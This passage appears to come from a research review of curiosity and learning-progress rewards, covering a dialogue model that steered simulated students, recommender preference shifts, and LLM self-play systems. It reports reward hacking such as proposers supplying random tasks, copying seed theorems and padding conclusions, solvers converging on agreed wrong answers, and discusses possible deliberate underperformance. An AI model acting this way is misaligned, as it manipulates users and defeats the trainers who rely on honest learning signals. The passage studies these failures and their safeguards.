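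These percentages are weak evidence of how often assistants would harm bystanders elsewhere. The grid is tiny, and the program that generates the main layouts puts boxes next to the user, so the assistant often has to move them. The bystander also follows a fixed route planner and never learns to avoid the assistant. But the experiment shows that an agent can take control away from others without any reward for doing so. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would also have no term for the bystander in its objective. Similarly, the flying agent in the block world left behind a landscape poorly suited to climbers.

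### A dialogue model that is curious about its user

A language model that talks to people can earn a learning reward by finding out about them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred either stories or hands-on activities. The model's extrinsic reward for good conversations did not take the student's preference into account. Wan and colleagues added an intrinsic reward at each turn for learning which type of student the model was talking to.

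A separate, frozen language model reads the conversation so far and gives a probability b(u) to each student type u. If u* is the true type, the simplest version of the reward is

r = b_after(u*) − b_before(u*)

If the teacher asks how the student likes to learn, and the answer raises the predictor's probability for the student's true type from 50 to 90 per cent, the teacher receives a reward of 0.4. It can receive at most another 0.1 in the rest of the conversation. The researchers can calculate the reward because they assigned each student a type. This differs from the usual learning-progress reward because the predictor itself never learns, and only its estimate of this student improves.

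The model learned to ask about the student's preference in the first turn. Wan and colleagues then had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare its conversations with those of a model trained on the extrinsic reward alone. The table shows the share of comparisons won by each model trained with a curiosity reward, first for adapting to the student and then for general quality.

| Intrinsic reward | Adapting, story students | Adapting, hands-on students | General quality |
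|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of the true type | 94% | 57% | 40% |
| Rise in the logarithm of that probability | 95% | 54% | 58% |
| Probability of the true type, paid every turn | 67% | 60% | 41% |
| Information gain | 67% | 82% | 33% |
| Certainty about the type, right or wrong | 0.5% | 96% | 65% |

The last row is directly relevant to whether such a reward can favour steering users towards answers that are easy to infer. With two types, the classifier is most certain when it gives either type a probability of 1, so the teacher can earn the full reward by making a story student look like a hands-on student. A reward for accuracy would penalise this, because the classifier would give the true type a lower probability.

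The model trained on certainty did very well with hands-on students and almost always lost with story students. In one published conversation, a student asks for stories and games, but the teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and starts a series of experiments, which the student happily goes along with. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the model acted to make the classifier assign every student to the same type. They attribute it partly to the extrinsic reward, which did not depend on what each student wanted.

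The certainty model also scored highest for general quality against the baseline. The judge for that comparison was not told what the student preferred, so a designer who checked only general quality could easily have missed the steering.

Rewarding accuracy can also create a bad incentive. When the model received the accuracy reward again at every turn, it learned to prolong conversations. If the classifier is certain of the true type from the start, this reward gives 0.5 per turn, or 2.5 over five turns and 5 over ten. A reward for the rise in accuracy totals 0.5 however long the conversation lasts. Rewarding only changes removed the incentive to keep the student talking, as with the cancelling rewards discussed earlier.

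This is fairly good evidence that a reward for learning about users can lead a model to steer them, at least in simulation. But the students were language models instructed to keep to one style, so the teacher could change what they said but not what they preferred. With real users, designers usually don't know a person's true type. They would have to check the model's guesses against what people later say or choose, and the model could influence both. A reward for accurate guesses might then favour changing people's preferences to match the guesses.

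*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that users engaged more richly after language models asked curiosity-oriented questions, though the value of these questions depended on context. This is an association, and the study examined what models said rather than a training reward. If the questions do cause people to say more, a model rewarded for learning about people would have another reason to keep asking.

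### Whether deployed systems make people more predictable

Companies seldom train recommenders on curiosity rewards. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), commercial systems are designed to get people to click, buy and spend more time on the platform. Like the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, such a system could still benefit from predictable users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that a recommender trained for long-term results has a direct incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They tested ways to estimate and penalise these shifts, but only on simulated users.

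Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The full dataset has about 51 million ratings by 15 million users. Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how much effort a user must make to show that their taste in a category, such as thrillers, has changed. It adds up the ratings the user gave between a period of unusually high interest in the category and one of unusually low interest, weighting each rating by how well the book fits the category. A larger total means the user gave more ratings, or higher ones, before the change showed.

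Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over 20 years, after adjusting for how many books people rated. This fits the theory that companies make customers easier to predict by making their preferences harder to change. But Rystrøm says the study does not provide a "smoking gun". The measure covers only about 50,000 very active users whose ratings changed enough to qualify, with few observations from the early years. Amazon's recommendations probably depend more on browsing and purchases than on public ratings. The study also had no comparison group without recommendations, so the rise could have come from changes in the books on sale or in who was rating them.

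Rystrøm also describes an earlier study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, which found that the films people saw became slightly less diverse over time. The decline was smaller for users who followed the recommendations than for those who did not, which suggests that the recommendations did not cause it.

Simulations have produced conflicting results on whether recommenders make users more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that recommenders trained on data they had already influenced made simulated users behave more alike, without serving them better. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) tried to replicate this but changed which pairs of users it compared. By that measure, two common types of recommender made users less alike than an ideal system that always knew their true preferences.

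The clearest evidence of a causal effect on people comes from a controlled experiment with predictive keyboards. In *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write 12 image captions each with different kinds of word suggestions. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system had not predicted. The keyboard offered the most likely next words, and people tended to accept them, but it had no reward for this effect. If a company later trained the keyboard on those captions, its predictions could look better partly because it had changed how people wrote.

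People also try to shape the systems that are learning about them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in a lab experiment that participants changed their behaviour when they thought this would get them better recommendations later. Someone might, for instance, avoid playing a song they like so that the system doesn't recommend more songs like it. This could make people's choices easier or harder to predict, depending on what they want the system to learn.

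## Language models rewarded for setting learnable tasks

Some language models now choose what they or other models learn from. In self-play, a proposer model writes tasks and a solver model trains on them. The two may be separate networks or one network with two prompts. A robot has to discover that fetching a box gives it new things to learn, whereas the proposer's role is to shape the environment the solver learns from. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes the proposer's goal as a "curriculum-shaping objective".

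Self-play is therefore the most direct current case of environment shaping. It is still unclear whether the proposer's reward favours tasks that teach the solver or tasks that only seem to.

### From games to language models

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to asymmetric self-play, a 2017 method that tends to produce tasks just hard enough for the agent attempting them. Researchers at OpenAI later used it to find goals for robots that handle objects. Automatic curricula, a related line of work, prioritize some tasks over others. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), they have selected tasks for intermediate success rates, learning progress, or regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result.

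A language model can write an entire task in words or code, but the solver's reward is often cruder than in robotics. Sundaram and colleagues point out that an answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong, so a near miss gets no reward.

Most language-model agents have no learning-based reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that they try many things by sampling from a fixed network, rather than choosing actions based on what they could learn from them. An agent studying a new material might test dozens of hypotheses in arbitrary order, without estimating which experiment it would learn the most from.

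The paper names some partial exceptions. AutoDiscovery rewards its search for finding hypotheses whose test results change the model's beliefs. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment. It worked best with a prediction-error reward and did worse with a learning-progress reward, because progress was hard to estimate. In another experiment, researchers trained a policy to maximise the learning progress of a frozen model that learns from its context. This worked only when the policy's actions did not change the environment, so the method cannot yet show whether such a policy would learn to shape its environment.

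### The Absolute Zero loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one network in both roles without any human-written tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one part hidden. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. The researchers supplied only one program to start with, which returns whatever input it receives. The loop then works as follows:

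1. As proposer, the network sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, Python's output becomes the recorded answer.
3. As solver, the network attempts the task several times.
4. Both roles earn a reward, and training updates the shared network.

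Every valid task goes into a store, even if the proposer got no reward for it, and the examples in the proposer's later prompts come from that store. The proposer's choices therefore affect its own future prompts as well as the solver's training.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average accuracy rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on maths benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on coding benchmarks. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports that models trained this way beat the originals when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but that the originals did at least as well when each had many. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do.

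In their general objective, Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward as the improvement they expect from training on the task, which is a form of learning progress. Measuring that improvement would take a training run for each task, so in practice they use the solve rate s, the share of attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

This difficulty reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost always fails, although its stated purpose is to favour tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once and 0.5 for one that it gets right four times.

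Other systems use similar signals. *Search Self-play* (2025) also gives the proposer a reward of one minus the solve rate, while *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives it a reward of 1 for a coding task if the solver's program passes some but not all of the tests. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) notes that researchers who train task generators by reinforcement learning generally have to run the solver on every candidate task.

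R-Zero, another 2025 system, uses a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half:

r = 1 − 2|s − 1/2|

This midpoint reward is 1 when four of eight attempts succeed and 0.25 when one or seven do. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with small bonuses for subtasks and varied actions. Its proposer explores a simulated household or a set of apps and has to complete its own task first, which shows that the task is possible.

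The target success rate is one half because many training methods compare a solver's attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the comparison provides no learning signal. With eight attempts, the chance of this is under 1 per cent for a solver that succeeds half the time, but 43 per cent for one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

Even so, when Chae and colleagues put the midpoint reward into the Absolute Zero system, final validation accuracy fell by 2 per cent. They conclude that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of its design. Their experiments cover one framework and two fairly small models, so they don't show that the difficulty reward is better in general.

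### Rewards for guesswork

Suppose a proposer writes a program that picks one of two outputs at random, and the check fails to catch it. One output becomes the fixed recorded answer, and the solver guesses evenly in eight attempts. The average of 1 − s is 0.5. There is also a 1 in 256 chance that every guess is wrong, in which case the proposer earns nothing instead of 1. The expected difficulty reward is therefore 0.5 − 1/256, or about 0.50. With k equally likely outputs, it is

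(1 − 1/k) − (1 − 1/k)⁸

| Equally likely outputs | Expected difficulty reward | Expected midpoint reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

None of these tasks teaches the solver anything it can use elsewhere. A real task that the solver gets right half the time initially earns the proposer the same reward as the two-output program. That reward falls to zero as the solver learns the task, while new random programs keep earning 0.50 each. Although the designers meant to reward learnability, the proposer has the same incentive to supply noise that a prediction-error agent with a remote control has.

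Solve rate can stand in for learnability only if designers keep noise out. If a program picks at random between two equally likely outputs, running it twice reveals the randomness only half the time. Some deterministic tasks are also noise to a particular solver. For example, a program might scramble a number thoroughly and report whether the result is odd. It gives the same answer on every run, but a solver that cannot follow the calculation still has to guess. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, acknowledges that its solve-rate reward "may imperfectly correlate with actual learnability".

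### Paying for measured improvement

Sundaram and colleagues' system, SOAR, trains copies of the solver and pays the proposer for how much they improve. The researchers used maths problems that a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had failed in all of 128 attempts. Training directly on such problems achieves little, because the solver almost never earns a reward. They used one copy of the model as the proposer and another as the solver, then repeated these steps up to 200 times:

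1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, without seeing the hard problems. The researchers divide these into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, they train four copies of the solver for about ten steps.
3. They test the copies on 64 of the hard problems. The reward for a set is the average rise in accuracy over the original solver.
4. They discard the copies and return to the original solver. If the average reward over the last three rounds is above 0.01, they keep one of the improved copies as the new starting point.

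A random program would earn nothing on average here, because practice at guessing its output does not help with the hard problems.

To test the questions, the researchers trained new solvers on the hard problems together with the question sets that had produced a new starting point. Given 32 attempts at each unseen hard problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems, these solvers solved about 19 per cent of the problems at least once. Solvers trained on the hard problems alone solved 9.6 per cent, and giving them four times as many attempts per problem in training added only 2.8 points. On another collection, HARP, the SOAR questions added 4.2 points. Proposers trained with the difficulty reward did worse, and one of the three produced questions that led to little or no progress.

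The useful questions often had wrong answers. A language model judge rated the answers fully correct for only 33 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent of the questions from proposers trained with the difficulty reward. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that for a solver that has stopped improving, a question's structure matters more than its answer. Rewarding improvement selects tasks for their effect on the solver, whether or not their answers are correct.

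SOAR's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each run took 32 GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) for 48 to 60 hours. *CompassPlay* tested its own version of SOAR with a different model, whose coding accuracy fell from 47 to 42 per cent over 20 rounds, which took 109 GPU-hours. But this was a single run, a tenth of the original maximum length, and it departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is weak evidence against SOAR.

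*CompassPlay* estimates improvement without training a copy. For each task, it calculates the gradient g, which shows how the network's weights would change to make a verified solution more likely. It does the same for a set of reference problems, giving g_ref. After a small training step of size η on the task,

fall in loss on the reference problems ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so a large gradient alone is not enough for a high reward. The proposer can therefore receive very different rewards for two tasks with the same solve rate.

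In the Absolute Zero setting, with 32 maths problems as the reference, this reward produced average accuracies of 58.4 per cent on coding and 50.4 per cent on maths, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 per cent for the difficulty reward. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the maths results varied a good deal between runs. A full run took 95 GPU-hours with this reward and 71 with the difficulty reward.

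### What a proposer could gain from a weak solver

A difficulty reward is higher when the solver fails more often, so a proposer might earn more in the long run by keeping the solver weak. Suppose the solver gets the proposer's hardest tasks right 25% of the time, which earns the proposer a reward of 0.75. If training raises the solve rate to 75%, the same tasks earn only 0.25. A proposer that cannot write harder tasks would have earned more if the solver had learned nothing. It could slow the solver's learning by setting tasks that are hard but teach little, or by changing topics so often that the solver forgets one while learning another. The incentive disappears if the proposer can always write harder tasks.

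Designers have noticed parts of this conflict. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) describes its solver's objective as partly zero-sum with the proposer's. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model inserts bugs into software and then tries to repair them. The paper's theoretical analysis finds that the bug-writing role has "several dominant strategies that can stop self-play from progressing".

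Standard training gives the proposer little credit for holding the solver back. In Absolute Zero, the solver attempts a task before training on it, so the proposer's reward for the task doesn't depend on what the solver learns from it. The training method also compares each proposal with others of the same type from the same round. If a weak solver raises all their rewards equally, the comparison cancels the increase. Over many rounds, the proposer has an incentive to hold the solver back, but it learns only from the current round, like the agents in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. As in that experiment, an outer loop could reveal the incentive, such as a designer keeping the training runs with the highest proposer rewards.

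SOAR's proposer could keep earning rewards even if the solver never advanced. The researchers return the solver to its starting point after each round unless its improvement passes a threshold, so the proposer can be rewarded repeatedly for teaching the same thing. If its questions raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points each round, just below the threshold, it would earn 0.009 per round and 1.8 over 200 rounds, though the solver would keep none of the improvement. Crossing the threshold might make further gains easier or harder. SOAR's training compares only question sets from the same round, so it would not directly reinforce staying below the threshold.

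The conflict could be worse when one network plays both roles, because it can lower the solve rate by answering badly on purpose. Zhao and colleagues' general objective adds the proposer's reward to λ times the solver's. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average total for a task with an intermediate solve rate is

(1 − s) + λs

When λ is below 1, the total rises as s falls, so a network would maximise it by succeeding only occasionally. The system as built gives the solver −0.5 for a wrong answer. With equal weights, the total becomes 0.5 + 0.5s, so deliberate failure lowers it. The system also compares rewards separately for each role, so training does not reinforce a wrong answer for helping the proposer. But a model that reasons about how it earns reward, as a late version of o3 seemed to do, might work out that wrong answers help the proposer without that reinforcement.

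Using one network to both write and solve problems may also discourage it from holding back. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) argues that practice in each role improves the other, because writing valid problems and solving them use the same skills. A network that damaged its ability to solve problems could become worse at writing them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses separate networks, so it does not test shared weights. Liu and colleagues alternate between training the proposer and the solver, freezing one while they train the other, but the proposer's tasks still determine what the solver learns next.

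A search found no experiments on whether proposers hold back their solvers. A direct test could compare proposers credited only for the current round's reward with proposers credited for rewards over many rounds, and measure how much their solvers learn. Repeating the test with shared and separate networks would show whether sharing a network affects the result.

A solver that stops improving is not enough evidence, since there are simpler explanations. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, show that two maths models improved for three rounds of self-training, from 37.1 to 40.3 per cent and from 45.3 to 50.6 per cent, and then gained little or got worse. They blame errors that built up in the answers the models generated. They also argue that designers select tasks by immediate results and ignore their long-term learning value. *Tool-R0* reports that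 self-play with smaller models often levels off within a few rounds.

The available results give little sign of holding back. Chae and colleagues took 800 questions from different stages of Absolute Zero training and had the trained model answer each one eight times. Questions from later stages were harder for it, as expected if the proposer set harder questions as the solver improved.

*CompassPlay* provides a more useful comparison, because one of its runs trained the shared network only as a solver, with no reward for proposing. That run averaged 55.0 per cent on coding and 48.0 per cent on maths, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 per cent when the difficulty reward was included. This suggests that the difficulty reward did not seriously hold the solver back, though a single run cannot rule out a small effect, particularly on maths.

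## How task-setting models exploit their rewards and what stops them

There is little sign so far that proposers hold their solvers back, but proposers have often learned to earn reward with tasks that teach very little. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tracked the questions that R-Zero's proposer wrote during training. A measure of variety in their wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, and the questions grew longer without needing more complex reasoning. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe a similar drift in mathematics towards theorems that are complicated but not fundamental.

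Some designers respond by changing the proposer's reward. Others leave the reward alone and filter the tasks before the solver trains on them.

### Training with and without a filter

*Survive or Collapse* compares these two approaches. Its filter, called a data gate, controls which proposed tasks the solver may train on. The researchers used one 4-billion-parameter model in both roles, on Absolute Zero's task of predicting a Python program's output. With the gate on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. Every response the system can parse enters when the gate is off, even if the program crashes.

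The researchers also varied both rewards. In some runs, the solver earned reward for matching Python's output. In others, it answered each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the share of the 16 that matched it, so an answer that appeared 12 times earned 0.75. The proposer's reward was the share of eight further attempts that failed. Depending on the run, an attempt failed if it differed from Python's output or from the output the proposer had claimed.

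They ran seven combinations on Python, then repeated them in a toy language with 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX. Every valid program in the toy language outputs exactly one whole number. The table gives the model's accuracy after training at predicting outputs. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the toy language.

| Standard for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Toy language |
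|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | Matching the true output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement among answers | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement among answers | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | Matching the true output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | Matching the true output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement among answers | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
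| Proposer's claim | Agreement among answers | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

All three gated runs learned, even the one in which neither reward used the true output. All four ungated Python runs ended up far worse than the untrained model.

When the ungated solver earned reward for matching Python's output, the training pool filled with programs that have no dependable answer. Some depended on the order of a set's members, which can change between runs because Python randomises the hash values that determine it. Others depended on how Python displays decimals (0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004) or on side effects, such as changes to a file. A solver can learn little from rewards based on such outputs. The toy language allows no such programs, and the same two combinations stayed near their starting accuracy when trained on it.

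When the ungated solver earned reward for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not the answer was right. Once all 16 answers match, each earns the maximum reward of 1, so training on this reward no longer corrects wrong answers. Within about 200 steps on Python, the average agreement reward exceeded the solver's real accuracy by almost 1, the largest possible gap. Accuracy also fell in the toy language, though not as far, so messy Python programs cannot be the only cause.

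A strict gate may only postpone this second kind of collapse. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on a fixed set of school maths problems, with no proposer. The reward depended on the probability the model itself gave that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, then fell sharply with longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the judgements of four models did not prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer in 1 per cent of cases largely did. This reward differs from agreement among answers, but the maths problems were sound throughout, so sound tasks are not always enough to keep a solver accurate when it grades itself.

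### Access to the truth and rewards for difficulty

Two of the ungated Python runs gave the solver an agreement reward but rewarded the proposer differently. The run that scored the proposer against the true output collapsed sooner than the run that used the proposer's own claims. *Survive or Collapse* calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Its explanation is that a proposer with access to the truth writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge most easily. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached an accuracy of 0.67.

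The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying how clean the programs were. It also does not fit well with the paper's statement that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The difference in speed seems to come from one run of each kind, so it could be partly due to chance.

The proposer's reward in this study is one minus the solve rate, so a task that the solver never gets right earns the maximum of 1, whereas Absolute Zero gives such tasks nothing. Without the gate, a proposer could earn full reward with a program whose output nobody can reproduce or, if it supplied its own answers, by claiming a wrong one. No run rewarded the proposer for tasks of medium difficulty or for measured improvement, so the finding that no reward works without a gate covers only rewards that increase with difficulty.

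Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested rewards for middling difficulty in *Evolve on Graph*, using questions about knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Their proposer earns the most when half of the solver's attempts succeed completely and half fail completely. One version of the system recorded only one answer per question, even when several were right. If a question has two right answers and the solver gives each half the time, only half of its attempts match the recorded answer, so the proposer earns the full reward for a question the solver has already mastered.

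To prevent this, Sun and colleagues run each question as a database query that finds every right answer, and check that the facts the proposer collected lead to exactly those answers. On a benchmark of multi-step questions, the solver got 50.6 per cent right with complete answers and 35.9 per cent with single ones. This suggests that a reward for learnable tasks needs a filter too, although the single-answer version also covered fewer types of question.

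The choice of reward still mattered once the answers were complete. On the same benchmark, a difficulty reward lowered accuracy to 42.6 per cent, and the midpoint reward used in R-Zero lowered it to 46.5 per cent. On an easier benchmark, all three rewards gave between 69 and 72 per cent. This is some evidence that designers should work on the reward as well as the gate.

### A leaky gate

*Survive or Collapse* also tests loosening the gate in stages. In the combination where neither reward used the true output, each task that failed the check had a probability ε of being admitted.

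With ε at 0.05, the gap between agreement and real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, but it was 0.004 at ε = 0.40. The average over several kinds of test was 0.329 at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so a designer who watched only the average could have missed the collapse on the task the model was practising.

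In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set ε to 0.05. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a gate that stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier run, which had the same leak from the start and did well, so chance differences between runs may be large.

Even with a strict gate, learning eventually stalled. In one gated run, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, gained more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals entered the pool, and admitting some of the rejected tasks did not help. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues more generally that self-play stagnates because the loop stops producing new information that the solver can learn. A gate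 cannot supply that information because it can only reject tasks.

### Copying the reference

A reward for the solver's measured learning gives the proposer little reason to write random programs, but it can fail in another way if the proposer can see what the solver is tested on.

*CompassPlay* estimates learning progress by comparing a task's training gradient with that of some reference problems. In the coding experiments, the proposer never saw these problems, and accuracy on each of the eight benchmarks was 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points higher than with the difficulty reward.

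The theorem-proving experiments had no separate set of solved problems. The researchers showed the proposer a seed, which was a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proposer wrote a new theorem. The seed's proof served as the reference. The proposer could therefore earn reward easily by repeating the seed, because the same theorem with the same proof has the same gradient, which gives the maximum score of 1.

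The proposer learned to produce near-copies of the seed. By iteration 75, these made up 96 per cent of the eligible theorems, meaning those that the solver could prove in some attempts and that were not among the easiest in the batch. With a difficulty reward, the share was below 1 per cent by iteration 40. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5 per cent of the eligible theorems were the seed with only the names changed.

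The estimate of learning progress may have been right about these copies. Practising a proof makes the solver more likely to produce that proof, so a copy brings progress on the reference. But the solver had already proved the seed, and the new theorems were meant to help it prove others.

To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

r = cos(g, g_ref) · (1 − J)

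J is the number of distinct symbols the new theorem shares with the seed, divided by the number of distinct symbols in the two together. An exact copy has a J of 1 and earns no reward. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and a J of 0.9 earns 0.095, while a less similar theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and a J of 0.4 earns 0.24.

With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5 per cent of eligible theorems from iteration 60 to iteration 150. A proposer could in principle lower J by renaming every variable, but at iteration 40 only 1 per cent of the theorems were renamed copies, and 4.5 per cent were near-copies once the researchers standardised the names.

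With novelty as the only reward, the solver proved about 8 fewer target theorems on average than with the difficulty reward. With alignment alone it proved about 3 more, despite the copying, and with both factors about 14 more. By iteration 150, the solver trained with both factors had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. It matched the difficulty reward's final total after 93 iterations, with 40 per cent less computing time. Each method had only one run in theorem proving, so the small differences in the number of theorems proved may well be noise, but the difference in copying is far too large to be noise.

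### Hard theorems that teach little

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* uses the same 3,323 targets but shows the proposer a theorem that the solver has not yet proved. The proposer must write a simpler theorem that would help prove it. The first part of the proposer's reward, which depends on difficulty, is zero if the solver never proves the new theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. Otherwise, it is one minus the solve rate.

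When this was the whole reward, the proposer eventually wrote theorems with long conclusions made of many statements joined by "or". The share of theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80 per cent, compared with under 10 per cent in the target set, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Such a conclusion is true if any one of its parts is true, so the solver may fail often because it has trouble finding a part it can prove, not because the mathematics is new to it. The proposer produced far more theorems the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer of the targets.

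The remedy is a third copy of the model, called the Guide, which scores each new theorem:

score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the target ranges from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero, however relevant the theorem is. A clear theorem with a relevance of 4 scores 7. The proposer's reward is the difficulty term multiplied by this score.

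With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as short and simple as the targets, but the solver improved only modestly. Curves fitted to the results predict that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the targets with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it, and these predictions vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data the researchers fit. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem seems to have mattered more. When the researchers removed both the unsolved theorem and the Guide, self-play did no better than training on the targets alone.

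Freezing the proposer keeps it from learning to exploit its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer wrote. A badly trained solver can also leave the proposer without reward. With one common training algorithm, the solver's attempts at each theorem became so alike that most theorems had a solve rate of 0 or 1, and neither rate gave the proposer any reward.

The researchers developed the Guide's scoring rules by reading the theorems from a long test run and telling the Guide to mark down the flaws they found, so the rules cover failures they had already seen. A proposer trained for longer might produce others, and the researchers expect the hardest problems to need a Guide that learns too.

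### Tasks without a checker

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, apply self-play to requests for advice, stories and other writing, where no program can check the answer. The proposer writes a request and a hint. A second model answers the request without the hint, and the proposer's main reward is how much less likely the hint makes that answer:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request, hint)]

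Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time. δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, whether or not the change is an improvement. The idea is that a hint changes the answer most when it contains something the model needed and didn't have. But the hint "answer in French" would make almost any English answer very unlikely, so in principle it could earn a high reward without teaching the model anything about the question.

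Huang and colleagues expected the proposer to exploit the reward with long or repetitive text, so they subtracted two penalties from it. The first is 0.03 for every 100 characters in a hint beyond the first 200, or 0.09 for a 500-character hint. The second is the share of the batch made up of the question and its near-duplicates. If a quarter of the questions are variants of one another, the penalty for each is 0.25. Both penalties are large compared with δ, which averaged only about 0.05 in the data they kept for training.

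They kept only the lower half of the δ scores, partly because they suspect that hints with high scores often give the answer away. The proposer therefore gets its highest rewards for tasks that the second model never trains on. The filter made a small difference. After one round, the average result across all tests was 35.0 per cent with the lower half, 34.7 with all of them and 34.0 with the upper half, which was about the same as before training.

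*R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in duplication penalties of this kind. These penalties compare questions only within a batch, so a proposer can repeat old questions in later rounds. They also compare wording, so a question about trains and a question about water pipes count as different even if both need the same calculation. R-Zero's questions became less varied even though it had such a penalty.

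Without a checker, designers also can't use the solve rate to measure difficulty. Yu and colleagues warn that a proposer may then swing between trivial tasks and tasks that are too hard to learn from. They also expect it to propose neat, familiar tasks more often than rarer, more demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

### Comparing the safeguards

Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee that an answer is right. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model to write programs. A proposer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do for every permitted input. A solver writes the program and a proof, and a verifier accepts them only if the program meets the specification. Ordinary software tests try only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass them.

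When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its programs, verified or not, its first-attempt success rate fell from 65.6 to 31.8 per cent on one benchmark and by more than half on two others. Giving the proposer a fixed set of example problems, instead of new ones each round, lowered average performance by 10.6 per cent. Removing the examples' difficulty labels lowered it by 5.6 per cent.

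Checking that answers are correct does not ensure that the questions are useful. The Lean proof checker verified the proofs in both theorem-proving experiments, but the proposers still learned to write renamed copies and long strings of "or". Wilf and colleagues' proposer had less opportunity to learn such tricks because they changed the examples in its prompt but did not train its weights.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it can miss |
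|---|---|---|
| Filtering out tasks with unstable outputs | Training on random answers | Fixed outputs that the solver can only guess |
| Hiding the reference problems | Copying them directly | Tasks that suit the reference but help with little else |
| Penalising copies | Repeated or lightly edited tasks | The same skill in new wording |
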